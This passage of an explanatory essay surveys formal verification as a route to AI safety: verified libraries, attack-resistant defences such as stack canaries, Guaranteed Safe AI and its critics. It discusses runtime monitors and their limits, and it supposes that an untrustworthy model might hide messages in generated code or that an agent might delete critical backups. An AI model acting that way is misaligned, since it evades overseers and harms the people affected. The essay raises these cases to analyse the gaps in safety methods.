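The refutation changes much less for verification in practice, because an exponent that grows more slowly than n can still be enormous. A hypothetical algorithm that takes 2 to the power of n/log₂ n steps would need about 94 billion steps for 300 variables, which is feasible, but more than 10²²⁶ for 10,000 variables. Whether SAT can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Ganesh, Seshia and Jha were relying on the belief that NP-hard problems are intractable when they wrote that they did not expect any solver to scale indefinitely on most kinds of formula, and the refutation does not contradict that belief.

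The refutation also does not make existing solvers faster. Solvers such as MapleSAT build their proofs with a rule called resolution, and Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988, without any unproved assumption, that some formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs. Such a solver cannot avoid these long proofs, however well it guesses. The new algorithms must do something that resolution cannot. The refutation does not affect the theorem about strings either, because that theorem rules out every algorithm, fast or slow.

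### Proofs for 123 software libraries

For ordinary software, the main obstacle has been the human labour needed to write proofs, which is falling quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

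The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running small test programs on enormous numbers of generated inputs. Claude's task was to prove that no input would cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs, for inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that each program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

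There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs below that limit, far more than 2³⁰⁰, but the number of cases alone doesn't make a proof hard. A program that reads a file usually repeats the same few steps, so one argument by induction can cover files of any length. The 300 units of a network each have different weights and don't repeat in this way.

OpenNET, a Russian technology site, gives more detail in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a security hole in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

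The specifications took almost no work to write, because the project converted the existing tests into formal statements automatically. They required only that a program not crash, which nearly everyone agrees on, so nobody had to describe what each library is for. A library that unpacks compressed files could therefore return the wrong contents every time and still pass. The proofs also cover only the functions that the tests call, in the way the tests call them, and only programs that do one thing at a time.

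This makes the comparison with seL4 somewhat lopsided. The people who verified seL4 proved that it meets a detailed specification, which is a much stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's project is a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. That standard is written in English, so somebody still has to check that the formal version matches it.

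## From proof to real-world behaviour: Ganesh beside other proposals

A proof that a program never crashes assumes that the processor works as described and that nobody tampers with the machine. Ganesh examined the assumption about tampering in 2015 and 2017, in work on what he calls attack resistance. This work deals more directly than the rest of his research with the difference between what a proof covers and what happens on a real computer.

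### Attack resistance

Programs written in C often contain buffer overflows, bugs that let an input run past the memory set aside for it. An attacker can use an overflow to overwrite the return address, the location of the next instruction to run when a function ends, and so take control of the program. Proving that a large program has no such bugs takes a lot of work, so operating systems add simpler defences based on a secret. One is the canary, a random number stored between the buffer and the return address. An overflow that reaches the address also overwrites the canary, and the program then shuts down unless the attacker happened to write the right number.

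To measure how good such defences are, Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa (2015), in *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems*, adapted a definition from cryptography. A defence d is attack-resistant if, for every program p in the class it protects and every malicious program p′ that the attacker wants to run,

Pr[p′ runs inside p + d] ≤ ε(n)

Here n is the size of the secret, and ε(n) must be negligible, which roughly means it shrinks exponentially as n grows. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues, 2017), which Ganesh co-wrote, compares the defended program with an ideal one that crashes at every overflow. The defence is effective if an attacker with limited resources has only a negligible chance of telling the two apart. Ganesh writes in his research statement that several well-known defences met this standard and that the analysis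 exposed weaknesses in others.

A 32-bit canary has about 4.3 billion possible values. After q guesses against the same canary, the attacker's chance of success is at most q/(2³² − q). Ochoa and colleagues assume one guess per millisecond, and that an administrator blocks the attacker after 2²⁵ guesses, or about 34 million. The chance is then at most 1 in 127. (That many guesses would take a little over nine hours. The paper has nine days, which looks like a slip.)

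A real attacker can do much better by overwriting only the first byte of the canary. The program crashes until the attacker guesses that byte correctly, and the attacker then moves to the next one. Each byte has 256 possible values, so four bytes take at most 1,024 guesses, or about one second at the same speed. The original proof is correct, but it assumes that the attacker always overwrites the whole canary.

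Ochoa and colleagues discuss this attack and suggest a repair. The computer runs two copies of the program with different canaries and shuts both down if their outputs differ. No single input can match two different secrets, so they prove that the attacker's chance of success is exactly zero, even if both secrets leak. They admit that, depending on how the copies run, an attack on one might disable the check on the other. The stronger theorem also assumes limits on what the attacker can do.

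The 2015 paper analyses a defence that scrambles a program's instructions, which stops attackers who inject their own code. On a 32-bit ARM processor, the chance that an injected instruction is valid is at most 1 in 34 million. The defence does not stop attackers who string together pieces of code already in the program. Ganesh and colleagues write that it would be "practically impossible" to show attack resistance without any knowledge of the attacker's technique, since new techniques can easily invalidate the assumptions. Their definition also leaves out attackers who only want to take a server offline, because it counts a crash as a successful defence.

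### The gap between model and world

An attacker is one part of a program's environment, and the rest of the environment raises the same difficulty. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) says that the environment model in a proof is there to make the assumptions explicit. Someone still has to check by measurement and experience whether those assumptions are accurate.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple formula for how errors in the world model, the mathematical description of the environment, weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

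The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it. An estimate based on ordinary operation may be far too low when an attacker, or an AI system searching hard for a way to reach its goal, looks for cases that the model gets wrong, such as guessing a canary one byte at a time.

### Verified AI, Guaranteed Safe AI and Singh's certificates

Verified AI comes from a group that includes Sanjit Seshia, Ganesh's co-author on the 2023 position paper. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) use the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. They write that it may be impossible even to list everything about the traffic that matters. If a verifier allowed for every conceivable behaviour, it would report so many unrealistic failures that nobody could use the results.

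They propose looking for assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the car can check while driving. If the proof shows that the car keeps its distance as long as the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than some limit, the car monitors whether that vehicle stays within the limit. They also specify the behaviour of the whole car, which avoids having to define a pedestrian or a stop sign. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down and doesn't mention the neural network.

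The car still has to measure that distance with its own sensors. If they miss an object, the monitor may report no problem. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes this as a general limit of run-time monitoring, because there is no independent record of the truth to compare with. Seshia and colleagues had found suitable assumptions only in simple cases. They published a later version of their programme in 2022, and it remains a research agenda.

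Guaranteed Safe AI is more ambitious. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and the specification is supposed to cover an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees of several strengths: a proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. The proposal is closely related to Verified AI. Seshia co-wrote the paper, which lists the 2022 version of Verified AI as a central example of the approach.

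The paper ranks world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is necessary. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. On these scales, a proof that a program never crashes on any input would be near the top for its world model and at level 3 for its specification. This placement is an inference, but it shows that such proofs are feasible because their specifications require very little.

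The best-known attempt to build Guaranteed Safe AI is a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, which Dalrymple led. *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, lists Ammann as its new director. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had dropped plans to fund a team to develop the necessary machine learning because it now expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon by default. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is turning its modelling and verification tools into open infrastructure and moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Software and chips are much easier to describe formally than most of the world, so this change brings the programme closer to the kinds of problems Ganesh works on.

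Gagandeep Singh, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, applies formal methods to frontier models themselves. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (Singh, 2026), the abstract for a keynote on 15 June 2026, describes certifying that models write secure code and assessing the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. Singh says the certificates generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. He also describes building agents that provably obey constraints on privacy and misalignment, and guiding a model's output with formal specifications, which resembles Ganesh's use of a verifier at inference.

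Singh doesn't say in the abstract what form the certificates take. One standard way to certify a model too large to analyse is to test it on a sample. If 3,000 conversations drawn at random from a defined set produce no catastrophic answer, the true rate in that set is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This is more informative than a benchmark score because it covers conversations that nobody tried. But it doesn't apply when a user deliberately picks the one conversation in 10,000 that produces a catastrophic answer.

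| Proposal | Object of the proof | Specification | Model of the world | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesh's synthesizer and verifier | One program, proof or equation | A formal property of that output | Very little: possible inputs and the rules of the language | Proof, if the verifier is sound |
| Attack resistance | A program with its defence | No overflow goes undetected | A described attacker with limited resources | Negligible chance of failure |
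| Verified AI | A whole system with learned parts | End-to-end behaviour, such as keeping a distance | Assumptions that the system monitors | Proof or probability, while the assumptions hold |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | An AI system or its outputs | Limits on harm in the world | An explicit model that includes its own uncertainty | Proof, upper limit on risk, or converging estimate |
| Singh's certification | A language model or agent | Secure code, conversational safety, privacy | The tasks and conversations in the specification | Certificate that extends beyond the tested cases |

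### Dickson: no adequate model of the physical world

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, answered its critics in early 2025. She considered Andrew Dickson's and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's critiques the most substantive.

Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs work on symbols, and that nobody has an adequate formal model of the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

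Biology is harder still. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson replied that predicting precisely whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a proof, someone would have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no defects or back doors.

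Omohundro answered that he wants engineers to *design* systems whose safety they can prove, which is much easier than verifying existing systems. For the DNA machine, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This is a good answer to the objection about simulating bodies, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are biologically safe, without a proof that its judgment is correct.

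He also argued that the known laws of physics already describe everything in ordinary human experience. Even if that is true, it doesn't help much in practice. The Guaranteed Safe AI paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, concedes that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

In reply to the charge that the world is too complex, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. That may be so, but people also have to be able to check the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when it includes human behaviour. They suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. They also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions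 about the world, and that a formal model at least puts them in writing. This is true, and a good reason to build such models, but the written assumptions may still be wrong.

In defence, Ammann argues that a model can be sound without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if the model cannot predict the exact temperature. For a virus, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If none can get the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The test is far more practical than simulating a body, but it only rules out harm that begins with the virus entering a cell on its own. Dickson had already mentioned another route, inserting the sequence into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

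Events since then have supported part of each side's case. Omohundro repeated a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and expected this to "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast was too cautious. In November 2026, Lean's checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help as much with modelling and specification. Claude's verification of 123 software libraries in 2026 was a real safety application, but it needed only a model of a processor and a rule against crashing.

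### Hatfield-Dodds: overclaiming

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs, and says he likes formal verification. But in his October 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), he complains that its advocates promise too much. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that proofs that treat the model's rounded numbers as exact have no bearing on the model that actually runs.

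Ganesh had described the problem of scale two years earlier. In the 2022 Dagstuhl report, Bardin and colleagues put the limit of the best solvers for neural networks at a few thousand nodes and asked how to reach millions. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about the parameters too, but says that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't need to verify them. Omohundro instead describes a "gatekeeper" setup in which the AI may run any computation but must submit a proof with its solution, and a simple program checks the proof before anything happens. This is very close to what Ganesh proposes for inference.

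Hatfield-Dodds also objected that a world model only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people listed the dangers and asked directly why each would or wouldn't occur. Ammann replied that explicit models let outsiders inspect the assumptions, and that a monitor can switch the system to a safer mode if reality departs from the model. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there were a guarantee. He has a point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests something stronger than a conditional proof with a monitor and a backup. That combination is still good safety engineering, and Ammann herself does not claim 100% safety.

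His last argument is about replacing general AI with verified tools, which he expects to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Anyone could also turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action, sending the answer to a robot, and repeating. In response, Omohundro proposes building infrastructure that refuses unproven actions. He admits that this gets harder if small models on phones become dangerous, because governments can regulate huge data centres much more easily than phones.

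### Which objections apply to Ganesh?

Ganesh has made no known public comment on Guaranteed Safe AI, Singh's certificates or either critic. Seshia's part in two of the proposals does not indicate Ganesh's opinion. What follows is inferred from Ganesh's published work.

Dickson's main objection hardly applies to checking code or mathematical proofs. A Lean proof needs no model of the world, and a proof about a program needs only a description of its inputs and of the machine it runs on. The objection does apply when the output has to do something physical, as with the predicted reaction products in the RLSF experiments. It also applies to attack resistance, because attackers can learn secrets from timing or power consumption, which a model of the program may leave out.

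The objection about billions of parameters applies to Ganesh's work on verifying neural networks, but not to checking outputs, which doesn't require looking inside the model. As for overclaiming, Ganesh claims improvements in accuracy, robustness and trustworthiness in his papers, but he doesn't guarantee in any of them that an advanced AI will behave safely.

That modesty leaves most of the danger from an AI agent unaddressed, because most of it lies in what the agent does with correct programs. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes files, and a solver proves that the script deletes exactly the files on its list. The proof is still valid if the list contains a hospital's only backups. A bug-free program can also send a series of ordinary requests that sets off an unknown fault in somebody else's database. The proof would have to cover that database too to rule this out.

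Many programs usually meet the same specification, and the verifier does not control which one the synthesizer picks. An untrustworthy model could use that freedom for its own purposes, such as hiding a message in the code. Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the solution is unique, so the AI can only give it or decline. That can work for a question with a single answer, but hardly for ordinary software, which people can write in countless ways.

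Ganesh's methods can still check some rules of conduct. "Write only to this folder" and "open no network connections" are statements about software, and a solver can check a program against them before an agent runs it. Some of Singh's constraints on agents may be of this kind. A solver cannot check "do not mislead the user" in the same way, because whether a sentence misleads depends on what the reader already believes, and no one has a formal model of those beliefs.
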